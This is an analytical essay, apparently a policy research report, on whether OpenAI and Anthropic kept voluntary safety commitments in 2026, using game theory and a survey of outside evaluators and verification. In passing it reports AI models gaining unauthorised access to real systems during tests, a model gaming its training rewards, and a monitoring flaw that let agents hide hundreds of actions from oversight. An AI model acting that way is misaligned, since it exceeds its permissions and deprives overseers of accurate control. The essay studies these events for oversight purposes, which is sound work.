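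Under the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule was in place by September and could explain why OpenAI stopped the run in question, but not why it stopped the others. The duty to have safeguards while developing a Critical model might explain more if the research model was as capable as Astra, because OpenAI had just learned that one of its safeguards didn't work.

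In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their findings support OpenAI's claim that its systems needed work, but don't confirm that the pause took place as described.

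### A model held back

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

This decision has a clearer basis in OpenAI's earlier promises than either pause. The framework requires safeguards before models like Astra are released. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it said those safeguards must cover unauthorised actions by the model itself, among other dangers. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable as Astra and exceeded its instructions too often, releasing it would probably have broken that rule. But OpenAI gave a general safety reason, and little is public about the tests behind it. A company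 might also hold back a model that does things its users haven't authorised simply because it is a bad product.

### Anthropic's pauses, with no promise to keep

Anthropic disclosed its pause only on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause followed several incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company stopped training unreleased models in its riskier environments while it built an automatic monitor for those environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold until staff could check them by hand or improve the monitor. Anthropic didn't say what share of its training the pause had affected.

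No commitment then in force seems to have required Anthropic to pause training. It had withdrawn its promise to pause in February. On 14 August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had probably stopped some of its riskier training by then. Coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relied on the company's own post, though Anthropic said it was planning an independent review of the incidents with METR.

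The post also describes earlier slowdowns, which Anthropic made without a public incident to respond to. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April, after it had dropped its promise to stop, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

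More delays followed in November. Anthropic put off its next training run until January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he also promised Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

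The 14-day wait is a unilateral commitment, but an experimental and modest one. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up with rivals. If so, the wait shows roughly how long a company thinks it can hold back alone, which here is less than a quarter of the time its chief executive recommends.

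UNN also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. That is close to the threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that greatly speeds up research. But GovAI explains that crossing the threshold mainly commits the company to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap and doesn't by itself require a delay. Amodei still says of Anthropic's belief that AI can be built safely, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His statement includes no test for when that point has come.

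### Karnofsky's forecast

When Karnofsky defended Anthropic's new policy in February 2026, he predicted that no frontier company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. A slowdown would not disprove his prediction if it were minor, depended on rivals slowing down too, or happened for another reason.

How significant the pauses were depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for about 25 of the 72 days between 21 July, when it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and 1 October, though the two pauses covered different work. That is very little compared with the pause Karnofsky had in mind, which might last years. But leads at the frontier are short, and a company three months ahead would lose more than a quarter of its lead in 25 days if its rivals kept going.

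OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals. It kept its largest training run on hold for two weeks after Anthropic said publicly that it didn't need a pause. Anthropic was probably holding back some of its own training in those weeks, but it hadn't announced this.

Karnofsky's forecast is best supported on the third condition. Anthropic's pauses don't count against it, because no policy required them. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the best counterexample, since OpenAI's framework did require safeguards at that point, but it is hard to know what the company would have done without that requirement.

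Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered in July that their models had broken into real systems, and both then stopped some training for a matter of weeks, although only OpenAI had a framework that could require it to stop. By the formula given at the beginning, a promise adds *s*(*a* − *b*) to the chance that a safeguard is in place. If OpenAI was certain to keep its promise but 80 percent likely to take the same precautions anyway, the promise added only 20 percentage points. The comparison with Anthropic is loose, because the incidents differed and neither company has published enough detail to show which stopped more.

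The framework's influence is easiest to see in the details of OpenAI's response. On 7 August, once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, not just training and evaluation. It also reserved its strictest security rules for work on Astra and other cybersecurity models. A company reacting only to the July break-in might not have limited those rules to these models. The framework therefore probably shaped what OpenAI did about Astra, but the incidents better explain why it stopped so much other work.

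### What the models would have predicted

| Model | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Neither company stops | Both stopped more than once |
| Assurance game | A company stops if it expects its rival to | OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after Anthropic said it needed no pause |
| Repeated game with copying | One company's pause prompts the other's | Anthropic's pause probably began before OpenAI announced its own |
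| Armstrong and colleagues' race | Close rivals take few precautions | Both took costly precautions in a close race |
| Fudenberg and Koh's pacing | Companies that risk a disaster slow down to the speed of safety research | Both stopped after failures of their own and resumed with new safeguards |

Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to describing these decisions. OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their capabilities, which is almost a definition of pacing. But in the model, each firm paces partly because the other would start racing if it didn't. Neither company gave that reason for its decision, and a company that cared only about its own losses could have made the same one.

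The single-round prisoner's dilemma fits companies' behaviour worst, although someone could defend it by arguing that the incidents changed the payoffs. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company $200 million but cuts the chance of another break-in from 10 percent to 2 percent. If a break-in would cost $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause saves an expected $400 million, leaving the company $200 million ahead whether or not it had promised to pause. If its rival's behaviour doesn't change these figures, it should pause whatever the rival does. The company then faces no dilemma, and its pause is weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise that went against its interests.

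Other results are harder to compare with events. Nobody can apply Han and colleagues' thresholds without knowing the risk of disaster. In the laboratory race, players tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, whereas in July OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar incidents. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because OpenAI disclosed a failure of containment, not a decision to take a safety shortcut. A handful of pauses can't show which model is right, since several models allow for the same behaviour.

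### Other reasons to stop

Security needs best explain how the companies behaved. Agents that can escape from a test could damage the developer's own systems or help someone steal its models. The companies mostly stopped work where a model could act on other systems, and resumed after they had repaired or monitored those systems, which fits this explanation. Security needs also explain why Anthropic hardened its defences in April, before any incident had embarrassed it. They explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because better containment inside OpenAI would not have made the model safe for customers.

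Pressure from staff may have mattered more at OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, though he also thought the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left, as had two others who had led safety work, but Axios didn't report why. Researchers inside the company raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is some evidence of staff influence in that case.

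Fear of liability is also a plausible motive. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents. After the first break-in, it would have struggled to argue in court that a second was unforeseeable. This would be a good reason to stop in August and again in September, but Anthropic took its precautions in February and April, before either company had disclosed any such harm.

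The companies also had to consider future laws. Rep. Ted Lieu's office was promoting a proposed AI Kill Switch Act around the time of the August slowdown. OpenAI asked California to amend Senate Bill 53 so that developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so it would gain from a law that made its rivals pay for it too. This doesn't make the request insincere, but it means a voluntary safeguard may cost a company less in the long run if the company expects the law to require the same safeguard of its rivals.

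Reputation is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's pauses than for OpenAI's. Both companies were preparing to go public, and visible caution might have reassured or worried investors. But a pause improves a company's reputation only if people hear about it, and Anthropic kept its April freeze quiet for months. The November delay is harder to interpret because Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised its money but had new shareholders to answer to.

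There is little evidence that a shortage of computing power caused the pauses, though it could have reduced what the companies lost from some of them. Anthropic is using the delay until January partly to set up computing systems that protect model weights better, and if those systems would not have been ready sooner, it lost less than six weeks of training by waiting. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Neither company, in describing its pauses, said how much computing power stood idle, which would be one of the better measures of what they gave up.

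## How hidden conduct changes the incentive to comply

Most of what outsiders know about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies that paused. In the repeated game described earlier, each company sees every breach, so this problem does not arise. Under that assumption, two companies with prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5 for breaking alone, 3 each if both keep, 1 each if both break, 0 for keeping alone) can keep their promises if their discount factor *δ* is at least 0.5. A company has less reason to keep its promise if a breach might go undetected.

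### Breaches that may never come out

Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that a breach becomes known to those who could respond to it. In this game, only the rival can respond, and once it learns of a breach, it breaks its own promise in every later round.

A company that always keeps its promise gets 3/(1 − *δ*). If it breaks once and then goes back to keeping, it gets 5 now. After that it gets 1 a round if the rival finds out, which happens with probability *d*, and 3 a round if the rival doesn't. Its total is

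5 + *δ*[*d* + 3(1 − *d*)]/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *δ* shows that keeping is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*(3 − 2*d*), or

*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

The condition is the same for a company that goes on breaking until its rival finds out.

| Chance that a breach comes out | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 0% | No discount factor is high enough |

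The same formula implies that a company with discount factor *δ* keeps its promise only if the probability of detecting a breach is at least 1/*δ* − 1. In an earlier example, a company that saw a 40 percent chance of the current round deciding the race had a discount factor of 0.57. It kept its promise under full observation, but when conduct is hidden it does so only if a breach is at least 75 percent likely to be detected. The required probability is higher for a company that thinks the race is closer to its end.

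Late detection also weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose a breach always comes out, but only after *n* rounds. The company may as well break its promise in all *n* rounds, so it keeps the promise only if *δ*ⁿ is at least 0.5. If discovery takes four rounds, the discount factor has to be at least 0.84. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, so a breach that only the next report reveals might come out a release or two late.

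A company may not be able to tell from its own losses that its rival has broken the commitment, even though it gets 0 instead of 3 when only the rival breaks it. If the company loses customers, the rival may have skipped a safety test or simply built a better product.

### Why honest companies end up punishing each other

If companies respond to evidence like this, they will sometimes respond to a breach that never happened. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm in a round when both companies keep their promises, and let *d* now be the chance of an alarm when one of them breaks its promise. After any alarm, both companies break their promises in every later round.

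Let *W* be how much more a company can expect while cooperation lasts than after it has collapsed. Cooperation is worth 2 more in each round (3 instead of 1) and survives the round with probability 1 − *f*, so *W* = 2 + *δ*(1 − *f*)*W*, which gives *W* = 2/(1 − *δ*(1 − *f*)). A breach gains 2 now and raises the chance of an alarm by *d* − *f*. Keeping is therefore at least as good if *δ*(*d* − *f*)*W* ≥ 2, or

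*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *d* − 2*f*).

False alarms count twice because they make an alarm depend less on what the company does and make cooperation less valuable by ending it sooner. If *d* is 25 percent, a false alarm rate of 10 percent raises the discount factor needed for compliance from 0.8 to 0.95. At a rate of 12.5 percent, even extremely patient companies break their promises. In this game, companies keep their promises only if an alarm is more than twice as likely after a breach as after honest conduct.

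The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published the classic analysis of this problem in 1984. In their model, firms in a cartel have agreed to keep prices high by limiting what they sell. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' sales, so when the price is low, it can't tell whether somebody cheated or customers are just buying less. Whenever the price falls below an agreed level, the firms fight a price war for a fixed period and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes firms that kept the agreement. They fight anyway because, without the threat of a price war, firms would profit from cheating.

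Two AI developers could be in the same position. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 50 percent chance of an alarm after a breach and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, both have reason to keep their promises. But a false alarm will end cooperation for good after ten rounds on average. Their discounted average payoff is 2.05 a round, compared with 3 if each could see what the other did. If they instead broke their promises for only five rounds after an alarm, the shortest period that would deter a breach, and then started cooperating again, the average would rise to 2.46.

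In the condition above, cutting the false alarm rate by one percentage point helps as much as raising *d* by two. An inspector who can clear an innocent company may therefore be more useful than one who catches a few more guilty ones. This gives a careful developer a reason to want inspection of itself as well as its rivals.

### What an outsider would need to see

Some promises are much easier to check than others.

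| Commitment | What outsiders can already see | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | Whether it appeared, and when | The full version, to see whether the public one omits anything important |
| Test before release | Published results and the behaviour of the released model | Dated test records, and proof that the company released the version it tested |
| Secure model weights | Very little, unless a theft comes to light | Access logs, network settings and the results of attempted break-ins |
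| Limit internal use | Almost nothing | Records of which models staff and AI agents run, and with what permissions |
| Pause a training run | The announcement, and perhaps a later release date | Records of what the company's chips were doing before and during the pause |

For the first promise, *d* is close to 1 as long as the deadline is clear. Anyone can look for the report.

Government institutes can sometimes confirm that a test took place. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The center later found two security flaws in the released product and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. But it can vouch only for tests it took part in.

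Anthropic and OpenAI have also run their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported. The tests covered only public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wasn't yet available. Tests like these can show that a rival's product is unsafe, but not whether the rival followed its own procedures before releasing it.

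Weight security is harder to verify, because a successful thief may leave no trace and publishing the defences in detail would help the next thief. Limits on internal use are even harder to verify. METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, so a developer could break its promised limits without its managers knowing.

A pause is hard to detect from outside the company, because chips that stop training one model can start training another or serve customers. Even a data centre's total power use might not change. Compute monitoring, which tracks how a developer uses its computing power, would have to record the purpose of each large job. The developer supplies that information, so someone would need to check it by inspecting a sample of the jobs. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the White House accord of September 2026 provides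 for this, and Anthropic counts information about its computing power as commercially sensitive.

Such records might have settled a dispute over OpenAI's promise to devote at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, claimed that the company hadn't kept it. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reaffirmed the promise, which left outsiders to weigh Leike's word against the company's.

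A company under pressure will tend to cut corners on the promises that are hardest to check. With a discount factor of 0.75, it keeps the promises for which a breach has at least a one-in-three chance of being discovered and breaks the rest. It might publish every report on time while neglecting its security, so a good record on easily checked promises is little evidence that it keeps the others.

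### Who may look and who may tell

An outside check raises *d* only if the checker can see a breach and tell someone able to respond, so the right to publish findings matters as much as access. If an evaluator would spot 80 percent of breaches but the company could keep half of those findings private, *d* would be 40 percent.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports and for the yearly check on procedures described earlier. Version 3.0 requires a full review of a Risk Report only if the report deals with highly capable models and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether a report meets these conditions. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment, including on whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it left out. Anthropic doesn't promise in Version 3.0 to publish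 the result of the yearly check.

METR has carried out several reviews of the first kind. METR (2026) examined the complete text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw five passages left out of the public version, as well as a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that rested on private evidence. Reviews like these can expose weak reasoning in a report, but a reviewer who works from documents may never learn of a breach that the documents omit.

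In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed closing that gap by having frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which would include offices, badges and laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to this unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team has six members.

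OpenAI signed agreements with its first four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, between the two announcements of access and Amodei's essay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

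| Check | Access | Independence | Who may publish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report, with only legally necessary cuts | No financial stake or close personal ties; under Version 3.0, Anthropic chooses after consulting its board and Trust | The reviewer, except for confidential information | Whatever the report omits |
| Anthropic's procedural review | Not specified | A third party that Anthropic commissions | Not specified | Whether Anthropic's judgements were right |
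| METR inside Anthropic | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | A non-profit that Anthropic chose | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | An outside firm that OpenAI chose | Apollo, subject to redactions of confidential information | Anything outside the agreed scope |
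| The accord's auditor | Not specified | "Independent", without a definition | Not specified | Possibly the whole report |

### What the evaluators can check so far

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators there have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. SecureBio needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will then consider giving SecureBio more access.

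OpenAI began with tighter rules for outside evaluators. The pilot that exposed the monitoring flaw ran from 21 July to 11 August, and METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't reveal on their own what OpenAI had cut, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

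The November agreements improve on this. Apollo, which has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

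As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For voluntary commitments, this is the most important limit of the agreements. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, another research group, will examine tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers look inside models. The assessors may discover a breach along the way, and what they learn about the models could be very valuable, but the agreements probably raise *d* much less than the word "embedded" suggests.

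The assessors also agree on a scope with OpenAI before they start. Suppose a company could cut corners in any of five areas, and an evaluator has time to examine one area each round. If the evaluator chooses at random and in secret, a breach in any one area has a 20 percent chance of being detected, which is enough to deter a company with a discount factor of at least 0.83. If they agree on the area in advance, *d* is 100 percent in that area and zero in the other four. OpenAI's agreement with METR combines elements of both arrangements, because METR sets its own priorities but only within the selected training run and the agreed access.

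thezvi concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge, because the engagements are short and the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That seems right as a description of the access. Whether OpenAI has broken the pledge is less clear, since Altman's promise apparently had no deadline and OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. It plans further "embedded engagements" in the longer term, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

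OpenAI also presents this work as supporting its commitments under the accord, which is plausible because the accord requires so little. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish. The board committee must ensure that the problems auditors find get fixed, but the accord specifies no consequence if they don't.

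The administration has since added some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor, but they won't know what the auditor found unless the findings are published.

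The government could check for itself. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. But in August *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration had kept its framework for such models private, so the public can't tell whether a company is following it.

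### Employees and courts

Employees see things that visiting evaluators don't, and a breach is more likely to be reported when more of them know about it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If only three people know, the chance is 14 percent. Assuming that a report reaches the rival, this drop would raise the necessary discount factor from 0.61 to 0.88. A company that confines sensitive decisions to a small group, even for good security reasons, therefore makes breaches less likely to be reported.

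Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with most staff, partly so that they can object if the public version is misleading. They can report a suspected breach anonymously and without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. If an investigation confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board and "may" tell the public. So an employee's report can lead to a correction inside the company without any rival or regulator hearing of it, in which case *d* barely changes.

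The chances that each of 20 employees will speak up are not really independent either, because one threat can silence them all. Until May 2024, OpenAI had clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Altman said OpenAI removed them so that people could raise concerns. More recently, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason apparently involved improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. thezvi thinks the dismissals could discourage others whether or not they were justified. All three have criticised the November agreements, saying they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

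A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records that it would not give an evaluator. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents, and some may become public. But courts are slow, and the company may have released several more models by the time the evidence comes out.

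### What it costs to be checked

Evaluators often need information that a rival would want. For example, a training method may explain both why a model is so capable and why it behaves dangerously. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

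Sharing evidence also creates security risks. Each additional person with access gives thieves another possible way in, and a report explaining exactly how to evade a company's monitoring would help attackers. Companies therefore have good reason to delay or redact technical details, but rarely to hide the conclusion, since an evaluator can report that a company didn't do what it promised without explaining how to break into its systems. Anthropic takes roughly this approach by giving evaluators the sensitive evidence and letting them publish their reasoning about the risks.

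Competition law creates a different difficulty. Competitors who agree to hold back products and monitor one another are doing much of what Green and Porter's cartel does, even if their aim is safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes an agreed pause among the ways companies might cooperate. The possible legal problems he examines include exchanges of commercially sensitive information and agreements that restrict output. He argues that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies even from cooperation that the law would permit. The American authorities had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, the year Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what companies could do together on safety.

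An independent evaluator could ease part of this problem. If it examined each company separately and published only whether each had kept its promise, rivals would learn what they needed for the repeated game without seeing one another's plans. Inspection wouldn't make an agreement to pause legal, but companies can allow it without an agreement. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

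Evaluators who depend on the companies they check may be reluctant to offend them. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture seems not to meet. Anthropic's standard for reviewers of its Risk Reports is easier for a large consultancy to meet, because it rules out teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

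Refusing payment from AI companies removes only some of the pressure on an evaluator. A non-profit with its own funding still needs access to a company's models, and the company decides whether to renew that access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had approval over which non-public evidence appeared in the report. If an evaluator published an embarrassing finding against a company's wishes, the company might not invite it back and might choose a more accommodating replacement.

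The remedy would be for someone other than the developers to choose the evaluators. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign an evaluator to each company for a fixed term. The evaluator's income would no longer depend on pleasing the company, and every developer would face the same inspection. But unless the law required companies to admit the evaluator, the company with the most to hide could refuse.

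## What a model cannot establish without verification

Most of the evidence about whether a developer will keep a safety commitment comes from the developer itself, and such evidence can prove little. This is a problem both for the developer's rivals and for anyone else trying to predict what it will do.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a company is adhering to a commitment, perhaps because a game-theoretic model suggests that it has good reason to. The company then publishes a clean report, meaning one that mentions no problems. A company that adheres would do this 95 percent of the time, and a company in breach would do it 80 percent of the time, since it writes the report itself and can leave things out. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the company adheres is now

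0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73.

Suppose instead that the company passed an outside audit that adhering companies pass 95 percent of the time and companies in breach pass only 20 percent of the time. Replacing 0.80 with 0.20 in the calculation gives a probability of about 0.92 that the company is adhering.

Ten clean reports in a row would also raise the estimate to 93 percent if each were an independent test. But a company that can keep a breach out of one report can probably keep it out of the next nine, so ten reports may be little more informative than one. A report in which the company admitted a problem would be more informative than a clean one, and would lower the estimate from 70 percent to 37.

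The analyst's starting figure also matters, and without an audit it largely determines the conclusion. A sceptic who starts at 30 percent reaches only 34 percent after the clean report, still about 40 percentage points below the other analyst. After the audit, the sceptic reaches 67 percent and the gap shrinks to 25 points.

### Conduct that fits several games

The starting figure would be easier to defend if analysts knew what companies stood to gain and lose, but outsiders can't see those payoffs. Suppose two developers each keep a promise to hold back a new model for a month. Either could have any of several reasons for doing so.

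| Why the company waits | What it does if its rival releases | What it does if its own breach would stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| It fears retaliation (repeated prisoner's dilemma) | Releases | Releases |
| It expects its rival to wait (assurance game) | Releases | Waits |
| Its model isn't ready to sell (self-interest) | Waits | Waits |

As long as both companies wait, all three explanations fit. If the rival released its model, an analyst could tell self-interest from the other two. But to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, the analyst would have to know what the company does when it thinks nobody can find out. Outsiders can't see that, though a surprise inspection might reveal it. Asking the executives wouldn't help much, because in all three cases they would have reason to say they waited for safety.

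This is partly why the pauses of 2026 fit several models.

### Promises that drop out of the count

Few of the most demanding safety promises have come due, so an analyst can't learn much about them by counting how often companies have kept their promises. Suppose a company has faced three situations that called for a costly delay and has delayed every time. A company that broke such promises 63 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of matching that record. To rule out a breach rate above 5 percent by the same standard, an analyst would need 59 cases without a breach.

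The promises developers have to keep first also tend to be the less burdensome ones. A developer has to publish a report with every major release, but OpenAI didn't place a model at its Critical level until September 2026.

Developers drop other promises before anyone can test them. OpenAI once said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but its April 2025 framework replaced that rule, as Fortune (2025) reported. A release that would have been a breach in March 2025 might have been allowed in May. Stelling and colleagues describe a similar case at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. A count of breaches would probably leave this case out, because the thresholds appeared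 only in a draft.

How an analyst treats the missing cases can matter more than the cases on record. Suppose a developer made 20 commitments. Eight came due, and it kept seven. It withdrew six others before they came due, and the remaining six are untested.

| What the analyst assumes | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|
| Only the promises that came due count | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| It would have broken the six it withdrew | 7 of 14 (50%) |
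| It would also break the six untested ones | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| It would have kept all twelve | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The record alone is consistent with developers keeping anywhere from 35 to 95 percent of their commitments. An analyst can narrow that range only by making assumptions about commitments that nobody has seen tested.

Even these figures depend on everyone agreeing about the eight promises that came due. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). More facts about the release might not settle the dispute, which is about what OpenAI promised.

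Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in that July, some safety experts argued that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. If the models involved had Critical capability, OpenAI's rule about halting development applied. An analyst recording that month's events would have had to choose between "breach", "kept" and "not yet triggered". More such disputes are likely while developers remain in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show whether a model's risk is low or high.

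### Few companies, watching one another

Better records would still cover very few companies, and the twelve with published frameworks resemble one another, since many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. They therefore provide less evidence than twelve unrelated companies would. If the average correlation between the decisions of *n* companies is *ρ*, they are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases for estimating an average. With twelve companies and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

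One company's conduct can also change the payoffs for the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that the harm accidents at American chemical companies did to other companies in the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry began to regulate itself. A serious AI accident could similarly make every developer more careful at once, and counting each developer's caution as a separate success would be a mistake.

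An analyst can influence companies too. Suppose two companies are in the assurance game described earlier, in which each keeps its promise if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Each puts the chance at 60 percent, so both would keep their promises. But if a respected forecaster publishes an estimate of 40 percent and the companies believe it, both will break their promises, and the forecaster's doubts will seem justified. An estimate of 70 percent would have seemed right too, because both companies would have kept their promises.

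A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, if regulators or customers respond by watching the company more closely. Research on past conduct can likewise lead to improvement. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found little sign that the chemical industry's safety programme was making its members cleaner. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits their research with helping to improve the programme.

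### What researchers could measure in the chemical industry

American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public confidence in them had fallen sharply during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

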